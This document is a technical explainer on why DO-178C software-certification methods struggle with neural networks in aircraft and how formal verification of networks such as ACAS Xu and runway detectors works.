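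If the programmer had forgotten the second condition, the code would pass the first two tests and fail only the third. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report decisions with more than 36 conditions in airborne code. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would require about 69 billion tests, which would take 22 years at 100 tests a second. Their tutorial covers the previous edition of the standard, but *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same requirements for each level under DO-178C.

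Full coverage is evidence that the tests were thorough and that the program contains no code with an undocumented purpose, but it does not show that the code is correct. *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from AVSI, an industry research group whose members on the project included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, explains that tests based on requirements, combined with a structure that reviewers can inspect, support the claims that the software does what it should and does nothing else. Neither claim is certain even for conventional software. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C seldom explains why its objectives are sufficient, so some of the confidence in the standard comes from experience.

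### Requirements without pixels

A high-level requirement for a landing network might be "detect the runway in every picture from within the operational design domain". The next step would be a low-level requirement that a programmer could turn into code, which here means a condition on pixel values. Engineers need the network because nobody knows how to write that condition. A runway can be lighter than the grass around it or darker than the snow, and glare can hide half of it.

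AVSI makes the same point about recognising pedestrians and cars. Developers have labelled examples instead of a specification, and AVSI considers these an inadequate substitute because nothing guarantees that they are complete or even representative. For example, Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river as a runway, an error that no written requirement would have prompted anyone to test for.

Developers can write requirements for average performance, such as a minimum overlap between the detected box and the true one in 99% of test pictures. Such a requirement is easy to test, but it applies to the pictures as a group, so it doesn't limit where the failures occur. Even when a picture passes, slightly altered copies of it remain untested.

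Collision avoidance is an exception because the lookup table that the network imitates is itself a complete specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored the entries it got wrong in a small extra table, which overrides the network. The networks alone reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system reproduced all of them. For HCAS, it took up little more than a thousandth of the original table's space.

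This check covers only the points in the table, and most real encounters fall between them. Earlier work on the same idea used proof tools to cover the space between points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time remaining. The extra table also cannot correct a false position. If spoofing shifts an intruder by 60 m, the system may give the advisory that is correct for the false position instead of the real one. Even this limited check is impossible for networks that use camera images, because no table lists the right answer for every possible picture of a runway.

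### What a weight is for

In the toy drone's code, the number 200 traces to a requirement, so a reviewer who finds 300 there can see that it is wrong. The same reviewer could not tell whether a weight of −0.37 in a runway network should have been −0.36. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) assumes that matching weights to particular functions is practically impossible, and concludes that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives.

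A developer could link all 2.25 million weights in one copy of Daedalean's runway-geometry network to the single requirement "locate the runway". The records of these links would be complete, but a reviewer could not use them to find a group of weights that responds to rivers.

Treating the weights as configuration data does not avoid the problem either. DO-178C lets developers keep such data in a file separate from the code, but Dmitriev and colleagues point out that developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a short list of options, but not for a large network.

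Dmitriev and colleagues propose using the trained network in place of the low-level requirements. Each multiplication in the code can then be traced to the network, but the link between the network and the high-level requirements is still missing. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, so they conclude that a network can meet everything the standard demands at that level. This could allow networks to be used for minor functions. But the approach works because Level D leaves out the difficult checks, and a network that guides a landing or keeps aircraft apart would probably need a higher level.

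### Full coverage from one input

Code for a ReLU network consists mostly of multiplication and addition. It usually contains only one decision, whether a unit's sum is positive, which it repeats for every unit. Almost any picture makes some units positive and others negative, so a single picture runs every statement and takes the decision both ways. Because the decision has only one condition, this also achieves MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a report of one randomly picked input reaching 100% coverage. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, makes the same point.

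A stricter developer could write out the code for each unit separately. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so the tests would have to take 300 decisions both ways. Two inputs could be enough if every unit was positive for one and negative for the other. In practice it would probably take more, and the tests might expose a unit that never switches on. But the network's output depends on which units are positive at the same time, since each combination gives a different linear function. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most cannot occur in a network with only five inputs, but two tests would still exercise at most two of those that can.

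Equivalence classes fail for the same reason. Cantone suggests treating two inputs as equivalent if they take the same path through the code. Many processors can compute a ReLU without branching, in which case every input to the network takes the same path. All pictures would then belong to one class, and a test on a picture of a runway would count as a test on a picture of a river. In conventional code, paths are a reasonable guide to what needs testing because programmers usually create a separate path where a requirement calls for different treatment, although the code can still fail for some inputs that share a path. A network encodes those distinctions in its weights, so its code paths don't show which inputs need separate tests.

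### Small errors in many inputs

Testing each input at its limits also misses the errors that matter most for images. A conventional test plan for TaxiNet might set each of the 128 pixels in its input image to 0 (black) and then to 1 (white) while leaving the others at normal values, which takes 256 tests.

Suppose one of the network's units gives every pixel a weight of the same size, w. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the unit's sum by w. The taxiing attack first succeeded with a budget of 0.028 per pixel. Changing all 128 pixels by that amount, each in the harmful direction, changes the sum by 128 × 0.028 × w, or about 3.6w. The network could therefore pass all 256 tests and still fail on a picture that looks almost unchanged.

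Testing every combination of black and white pixels would take 2¹²⁸ tests, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Conventional software can also have inputs that are harmful only in combination, but its requirements specify which inputs interact, whereas no requirement does this for pixels. MC/DC also requires testers of conventional software to try the conditions that appear together in a decision.

Even the smallest possible changes are too numerous to test. If the pixels have 256 grey levels, each one can go down a level, stay the same or go up one. That gives 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, versions of a single 128-pixel picture (slightly fewer if some pixels are already black or white). A computer that had tested a billion versions a second since the universe began would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. A budget of 0.028 is about seven grey levels in each direction, which gives 15 choices per pixel and about 10¹⁵⁰ versions.

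Nobody tests every input to conventional software, because even two 32-bit numbers have about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The number of possible inputs is therefore not a sufficient objection to relying on tests of a network. The tester needs a good reason to extend the result of one test to nearby inputs. In conventional code, the requirement and the visible path through the code provide that reason. For a network, it would have to be a proven limit on how far the output can change between one tested picture and the next, which tests alone cannot provide.

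### Three billion hours

If neither a network's requirements nor its structure supports an argument for safety, developers can still treat it as a black box and run it until the record shows that it rarely fails. Luettig and colleagues describe how the safety assessment sets the target, a maximum probability per flight hour for each kind of failure, according to its severity. For catastrophic failures of an airliner, the usual maximum is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

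Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester needs a failure-free test long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. For a failure rate λ and a test of T hours, that chance is e^(−λT). Setting it to 0.05 gives T = 2.996 / λ, or about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would take 342,000 years, and a fleet of a thousand would take 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

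Conventional software could not pass such a test either, and DO-178C does not require it to. AVSI notes that safety assessments assign no failure rate to software. They assume that a sufficiently strict development process keeps design errors out. A network removes part of the basis for that assumption, so the safety argument has to rely more on testing. But AVSI cites a 1993 analysis by Butler and Finelli concluding that testing alone cannot provide the confidence needed.

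In simulation, a thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would finish the required hours of testing in about four months. But they would measure the failure rate only in the simulator. Good results in one simulator may not carry over to another, as the detector trained only on X-Plane pictures showed, let alone to a real aircraft.

### Chance failures and chosen inputs

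Even a correctly measured failure rate would not show how a network would perform under attack, because the rate depends on how often harmful inputs occur by chance, and an attacker chooses them deliberately.

Suppose that one in 10¹³ of the slightly altered versions of any picture TaxiNet receives would cause an accident. If ordinary camera noise produces one of these versions at random every second, or 3,600 an hour, the accident rate is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target. But each picture has about 10⁶¹ versions, so about 10⁴⁸ of them are harmful. An attacker who can compute one and get it into the system will cause an accident every time. The probability of an accident then depends on whether someone attacks and has the means to succeed, which no amount of ordinary flying can measure.

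The example is simplified, because a single bad image seldom causes an accident in the closed loop. An accident usually takes several in a row, which is even less likely to happen by chance, but an attacker can supply the whole sequence. In the taxiing tests described earlier, calculated changes steered the aircraft off the taxiway, while random changes under the same size limit did not.

Test hours can also be a poor guide to safety when errors arise naturally. An error rate measured on one set of routes holds only if later flights meet similar conditions. A drone that moves to a district with taller buildings will receive reflected satellite signals more often, so the old rate will no longer apply.

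### Correct code and correct behaviour

In some respects, a network is easier to verify than conventional software. It has a fixed size, and its code needs no loops whose length depends on the input. An ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 units does 13,000 multiplications for every encounter, so engineers can work out its running time and memory use in advance. Once its weights are fixed after training, its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, as Bezzecchi and colleagues emphasise, and a tester who finds a failure can reproduce it.

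Conventional methods are well suited to checking that this kind of code is implemented correctly, meaning that the software on the aircraft computes the same function as the trained network. The trained network is an excellent specification for this check, because developers can calculate the expected output for any input with the training software and compare it with the output on the aircraft's computer.

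Developers have to compare the trained network with its onboard copy because the two run on different computers. They train networks on powerful machines, often in programming languages unsuitable for avionics, and then transfer them to small onboard processors. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle discrepancies. Suppose a collision-avoidance network chooses the action with the lowest score, and a left turn scores 0.501 while a right turn scores 0.502. A rounding error of 0.002 is enough to reverse the choice. They add that checking each software or hardware item separately cannot show whether the copy matches the original, so developers have to check again once the parts are working together.

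A DO-178C test campaign can detect a weight that was copied incorrectly, but it cannot reliably detect mistakes the network has learned, which even a perfect copy reproduces. The attacks on TaxiNet exploited what the network had learned and did not depend on a coding error. AVSI therefore calls the existing guidance necessary but insufficient for machine learning.

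## Proving properties of a network on its own

Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical function and proves what outputs it can produce for a whole set of inputs, including every value between the tested ones.

### Stating the question

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, a study by Boeing and Imperial College London, give the standard form of the problem. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the solver has to decide whether

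f(x) is in Y for every x in X

Both sets must be definable by linear inequalities, such as "the distance is at least 12,000 feet" for X and "the score for a strong left turn is lower than the score for a weak one" for Y.

Local robustness is one case of this problem. For an input x₀ that the network handles correctly, X contains every input that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, and Y contains every output that leads to the same decision as x₀. If the property holds, no attack that changes each coordinate of x₀ by at most ε can change the decision. The proof covers only the inputs around x₀, so the next camera image needs its own proof.

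For a network that marks the corners of a runway, Y could require each of the eight coordinates to stay within one pixel of its true value. In the earlier example, a 45 m runway seen from 3,000 m was 45 pixels wide. If both edges are off by a pixel, the measured width can fall to 43 pixels, so the distance could still be wrong by about 140 m even if the proof succeeds. The developer therefore has to start from the position error the aircraft can tolerate and work back to a limit in pixels.

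Most solvers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it. A solver is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Incomplete solvers are faster but sometimes return "unknown".

### Bounding and splitting

Consider a network with two units that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, its output ranges from 0 to 1.

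Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. Each of the two units can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. The upper limit is too high because one unit outputs 1 only when x = 1 and the other only when x = −1. The range is sound but loose, so it can prove that the output stays below 3 but not that it stays below 1.5, although both are true.

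Splitting the inputs at x = 0 gives the exact output range. For x above 0, the second unit is off and the output is x. For x below 0, the first unit is off and the output is −x. The output ranges from 0 to 1 in both halves.

Linear bounds can avoid the split. Instead of two numbers, they give each unit two straight lines, one above its output and one below. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

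ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the upper limit is exact. For the lower line, any αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and a well-chosen α makes the bounds tighter. CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, propagates such lines through all the layers of a network. Some in-flight filters compute similar bounds for each new input.

Linear bounds alone don't always show whether a property holds. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) and its output must stay below 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The line above the first unit is again (x + 1)/2, and the best line below the second is 0.25·(x − 0.5). Together they give an upper limit of 0.75, which is above 0.6 and so neither proves nor refutes the property.

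Branch and bound then splits the problem at x = 0, where the first unit switches on. Below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. Above 0, the first unit outputs exactly x, and the line 0.5·(x − 0.5), which lies below the second unit's output, gives an upper bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both branches stay below 0.6, so the property holds without a split on the second unit, even though that unit also switches within the range.

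The leading solver, α,β-CROWN, does this on a large scale. It adjusts the α values by gradient steps, includes the consequences of each split in the bounds, and uses graphics processors for speed. It won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for these tools, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

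### Why the cost can explode

If bounds never settled a branch early, the solver would have to try every on-off pattern of the units. For an ACAS Xu network, that could mean all 2³⁰⁰ patterns counted earlier.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. The proof uses ReLU units to compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "or". Requiring several such expressions all to equal 1 gives a logical "and". A network can therefore encode any puzzle built from these parts, so a solver that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, which no known method is.

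Most networks are far from this worst case, because most patterns place contradictory conditions on the input. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with two inputs and one layer of 20 units. It has about a million conceivable patterns, but only 91 occur in the square of inputs they studied. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 20 lines can cut a plane into at most 211 pieces.

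The same geometry helps with the ACAS Xu networks, because they have only five inputs. The 50 units of the first layer can produce at most about 2.4 million patterns, compared with about 10¹⁵ if each unit could switch on or off independently. Each later layer can split every piece of the input space by up to the same factor, so the six layers together can produce at most about 10³⁸ pieces. That is still too many to list one by one, but good bounds can rule out huge numbers of them at once. With thousands of inputs, as in an image network, the geometry rules out far fewer patterns.

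### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex can't handle ReLU units directly, so Katz and colleagues give each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allow the output to differ from what the ReLU function would give for that input.

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this works. Suppose the solver has to find an x between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every variable at 0, which violates the output requirement, so it raises the output to 0.5. The sum then requires the first unit to output 0.5, but that unit's input is still 0. The solver repairs the mismatch by raising the input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every equation now holds, and the solver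 has its answer without splitting on either unit.

Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on the other units as it searches, and a unit that can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the rest often needed no split.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Given eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks and four hours for each, the best of them answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

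### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that a collision-avoidance system should have, and tested each on the networks it applied to. In the table, "Clear" means the clear-of-conflict advisory, and the last column gives the average time per answered case.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear stays within a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 2.7 hours |
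| 2. Same situation: clear never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 38 minutes |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not clear | 42 | All proved | 11 minutes |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not clear | 42 | All proved | 5 minutes |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
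| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and left five undecided. The answers took about ten days of computing, not counting timeouts. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, in which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

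Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points in one network. Proofs took much longer with larger budgets. At one point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for a budget of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. At another, Reluplex found an adversarial input within 0.05 and proved there was none within 0.025. The same budget applies to distances, angles and speeds, so it presumably refers to rescaled inputs, and the paper doesn't convert it into feet or degrees.

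The ten properties are now a standard benchmark. The competition has 186 questions, including the first four properties on all 45 networks, and allows 116 seconds for each question, or six hours in total. Every average in the table is longer than 116 seconds, so a solver that answers a question in time is faster than the 2017 average for that property, though it runs on newer hardware.

Ladner and colleagues also describe a benchmark that makes existing verification problems harder, including some from ACAS Xu. Its software rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that could be either on or off. Equivalent networks can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, which gives developers a reason to choose a form that suits the solver.

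### From a few inputs to an image

Kouvaros and colleagues verified two Boeing networks, and their results show how much the number of inputs matters. One network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower by estimating the probability of a collision with a vehicle on the ground. Its eight inputs describe the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of the vehicle, and it has two layers of 128 units. The landing system rejects the approach if the probability exceeds 0.75.

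This network ends with a sigmoid, a curved function that the solver, Venus, could not handle. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a sigmoid input of about 1.10, so the researchers checked the input against 1.10 instead. Each check took Venus less than a second.

The other network classifies objects in colour pictures of 255 by 255 pixels and has about 100,000 units. Kouvaros and colleagues chose 20 pictures that it classified correctly and gave Venus two hours for each.

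| Budget ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, adjacent grey levels in an ordinary 256-level digital picture differ by about 0.004. The budget with a complete set of proofs is a fortieth of that, so it excludes even the smallest change the picture file could record. The taxiing attack described earlier needed a budget of 0.028.

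Since then, solvers have improved and developers have learned to train networks that are easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for several such networks, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per picture. On 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, with a budget of two grey levels, one network classified 84% of ordinary pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66%. With a budget of eight grey levels, close to that of the taxiing attack, a network of the same design classified only 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%.

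The competition also includes much larger networks, one with 138 million parameters and another with about 1.2 million inputs. But some questions about the 138-million-parameter network allow only a single pixel to change, and a question's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean any solver can answer it.

For landing, it is feasible to prove properties of networks that classify 32-by-32-pixel pictures, at least for small perturbation budgets. Daedalean's runway-geometry network takes a crop with 16 times as many numbers, and its six outputs have to be accurate, not just on the right side of a threshold. The network that finds the runway in a 12-megapixel picture takes about 36 million numbers as input, 30 times as many as the largest input in the competition.

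### Changes of camera viewpoint

A pixel budget also describes camera movement poorly. Suppose the runway's painted edge has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt next to it 0.3. If the camera turns and shifts the picture by one pixel, some pixels along the edge change by 0.6 and most others hardly change. A budget that covers this shift must let every pixel change by 0.6, which also allows pictures with no visible runway. A budget of 0.01 covers a shift of only about a sixtieth of a pixel.

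Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, replace the pixel budget with a range of camera movements. The work comes from the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. They assume that the scene is flat, which is reasonable for a runway, and that nothing blocks the view. An exact formula then gives the point in the original picture that each pixel shows after the camera moves. The pixel's new brightness is a blend of the original pixels nearest that point, so it follows a known curve as the camera turns.

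The solver needs straight lines that are certain to lie above and below this curve. The software first fits a line to sample points, but the curve may cross the line between samples. The software then calculates the maximum rate at which the gap between line and curve can change. Suppose the curve is 0.01 beyond the line at one angle and 0.03 beyond it 1° away, and the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Between those angles, the curve is at most (0.01 + 0.03 + 0.1)/2 = 0.07 beyond the line. The software can move the line outward by 0.07, or take more samples and move it less. Venus then receives lines that tie every pixel to the same camera movement, so the pixels can no longer change independently.

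Durand and colleagues tried this on a network that reports whether a runway is visible. They trained it on pictures from LARD, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current solvers, and left out those in which the runway was barely visible. The network still missed 26 of 187 visible runways. Of the pictures the network classified correctly, the method certified 16% against camera movements of 10 cm and 1% against rotations of 1°.

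An airliner on approach covers 10 cm in less than two milliseconds. With a 60° field of view, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts a runway 300 m away by about a hundredth of a pixel in such a small picture, and turning the camera 1° shifts the runway by about half a pixel. It would be surprising if such small shifts changed the network's answer in most pictures. The study doesn't separate uncertified pictures that have a counterexample from those the solver left undecided, so the low percentages could reflect the solver's limits as well as weaknesses in the network.

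The network was not trained for robustness, and such training might raise the figures. Larger movements would lower them. In the same study, a network that reads handwritten digits was certified on 76% of images for rotations of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5°, and none for up to 10°. The competition has its own indoor benchmark for camera movement, which gives movements of 0.01 mm and 0.00025° as examples.

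### Checking every entry in the table

For collision avoidance, developers can get around much of this difficulty by checking the network against its lookup table. Christensen and colleagues measured the overhead of doing this for the combination described earlier, called a safety net, in which a small extra table overrides the network's mistakes.

HCAS, the system for turns, uses 40 networks, each covering 53,792 table entries. VCAS, the system for climbs and descents, uses nine networks, each covering about 4 million entries.

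| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Memory for the extra table | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The nine VCAS networks take up less memory than the 40 HCAS networks, but the table of their mistakes is far larger and accounts for nearly all of the VCAS system's memory. The researchers estimate that a more compact file format would cut the VCAS total to about 20 MB. Speed is not a problem because the system issues only one advisory a second.

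Real encounters fall between the table's entries, so the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. The network therefore only receives inputs that the developers have checked, which removes the unexpected mistakes between test points that adversarial searches exploit. However, the rounding is coarse because HCAS has only 41 values for the intruder's direction. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart and the rounding error can reach 4.5°. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring entries instead, so the two systems can give different advisories for the same encounter.

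The earlier version that used proof tools to cover the space between entries divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes. It first ran a fast, bound-based solver on each box, then used Reluplex and another exact solver where the bounds were inconclusive. It added any box without a proof to the extra table. The solvers had to handle only three inputs because the speeds and the time remaining were fixed.

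The newer systems are simplified too. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network. Checking them at 20 microseconds each would take less than seven hours per network, which is practical. Storing the mistakes could be harder. If each network still got 0.35% of its entries wrong, the extra table would need about 4 million entries per network, and the error rate might well be higher for a more complicated table.

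### Whether the property is the right one

A solver checks a property as written, which may not be the one required for safety. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the developers judged this acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

A proved property can also be less useful than its description suggests. Property 3 sounds like a basic guarantee that the network will not report "clear" when another aircraft is approaching head-on, but the formal version covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, and even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 7 m sideways in that time. The proof rules out an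 absurd advisory at that point, but it does not show whether the network warned the aircraft in time.

Local robustness has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the right decision is the same everywhere within the budget. In Boeing's collision-risk network, more of the samples that led to a collision failed the robustness test as the budget grew. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that larger changes can turn a collision into a safe landing, in which case the network would be right to change its answer. When they varied one input at a time, changing the vehicle's speed altered the most decisions, probably because a slower vehicle may no longer reach the aircraft's path. Proving robustness also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a network that consistently mistakes a river for a runway could still be provably robust to small pixel changes.

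All of these properties concern one decision at a time. Whether a series of decisions keeps two aircraft apart depends on how the aircraft move in response, which is not part of the network.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round after almost every step. In exact arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Two computers that add up a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get different results from the same weights.

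The solver, Reluplex, also rounds its numbers, because using exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It checks its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee their soundness.

The competition has had to make rules for such cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one solver could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves with fixed software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the solver that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result doesn't count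 against a solver that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues accept that no rule of this kind can settle the closest cases for every computer.

A developer can allow for rounding by proving that the correct advisory has the best score by some margin. Suppose a proof shows that its score is better than every other by at least 0.01 throughout X. If rounding on the aircraft's computer changes each score by less than 0.005, the correct advisory will still have the best score. This method requires a reliable limit on the rounding error, and it fails near a boundary between two advisories, where the margin shrinks to zero. At least one solver in the competition, PyRAT, also accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor.

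Solvers can contain programming errors as well. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes questions with known answers to catch faulty solvers. One set of these questions consists of logic puzzles turned into networks, much as in the proof that the problem is NP-complete. Developers built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool. Durand and colleagues have also had to correct their code, and in April 2026 they restored a term missing from the calculation of the steepest possible change. If the calculated limit is too low, the lines may not enclose the curve, and the software could certify a picture it should not.

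## Proving safety with the network steering the aircraft

Two aircraft can collide even when a collision-avoidance network gives the right order every time, because pilots take time to respond. Suppose an intruder is just above the aircraft and the network orders a descent. The pilot responds three seconds late and is still following an earlier order to climb, so the aircraft passes above the intruder. The right order is now to climb, and the network gives it just as the pilot starts to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found that such reversals could continue until the aircraft collided.

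A proof of safety has to cover the whole closed loop, in which the sensors measure the state of an encounter (the positions, headings and speeds), the network chooses a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre leads to a new state a second or so later. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from given starting states. If it includes no collision, the system is safe, provided that the assumptions about the sensors and the aircraft's movements hold. Software can check this by working forwards from the starting states or backwards from possible collisions.

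### Working forwards from the start

Julian and Kochenderfer divide all possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a solver finds every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it, using the bounds on single outputs described in the previous section. The software then works out where the aircraft could be one second later under each advisory, and marks every cell that this region touches. It repeats this step from the marked cells. The proof fails if the software marks a collision cell. If the set of marked cells stops changing before that, the system is safe for all future time, because further steps would produce the same set.

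The marked cells include every state that can occur, but also many that cannot. Suppose the cells are 10 ft high, an intruder's relative altitude is somewhere between 0 and 10 ft, and it rises by exactly 3 ft a second. After one second it is between 3 and 13 ft. That range touches two cells, so the software marks everything from 0 to 20 ft. After ten seconds the marked cells span 110 ft, although the real range is still 10 ft. With 2 ft cells they would span 30 ft, but there would be five times as many cells, or 125 times as many if the software divided three dimensions this finely.

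The network adds to this over-approximation. If a cell includes points where the network would steer left and points where it would steer right, the software has to treat both turns as possible from every point in the cell.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, followed boxes of states as they moved instead of using a fixed grid. Each box can lead to five new ones, one for each advisory, so a single box could become 95 trillion after 20 decisions. They therefore kept at most five boxes at a time and merged the closest pairs with the same advisory. Merging saves time but increases over-approximation, because a merged box has to enclose both of the old ones and the space between them.

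They applied the method to the ACAS Xu networks for two aircraft at the same altitude, one flying at 700 ft/s and an intruder flying straight at 600 ft/s. The encounter began when the intruder came within 8,000 ft. After about 12 days of computing, they proved that 90.3% of the starting states never led to a separation of less than 500 ft. The other 9.7% are undecided. In many of these, the intruder approaches from the left or right, where the proofs covered only about 75% of the starting states.

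### What the forward proofs established

Julian and Kochenderfer studied two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X. The first, VerticalCAS, issues instructions to climb or descend. Its nine networks have only 125 hidden units each. The proof assumes that the intruder aircraft stays level. It defines a collision as a near midair collision (NMAC), in which the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically and less than 500 ft apart horizontally.

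The proof also needs limits on how the pilot responds. The basic case assumes an acceleration of exactly 12.2 ft/s² after a first order to climb or descend, and 13.4 ft/s² after a stronger one. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed increasingly large differences from these values.

| Allowed difference in acceleration | Least vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
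| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

A pilot who responds at 7.2 ft/s² instead of 12.2 is therefore still safe, by a margin of 1 ft. At 6 ft/s², the software could no longer rule out a collision. A collision might still be impossible, because the 12 ft may result from over-approximation.

When the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds, the software found many reachable collisions, caused by the reversals described above. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that makes the system keep its previous advisory instead of reversing a second time. With this rule and the basic accelerations, the proof succeeded. No test of single outputs would have revealed the fault, which they fixed without retraining the networks.

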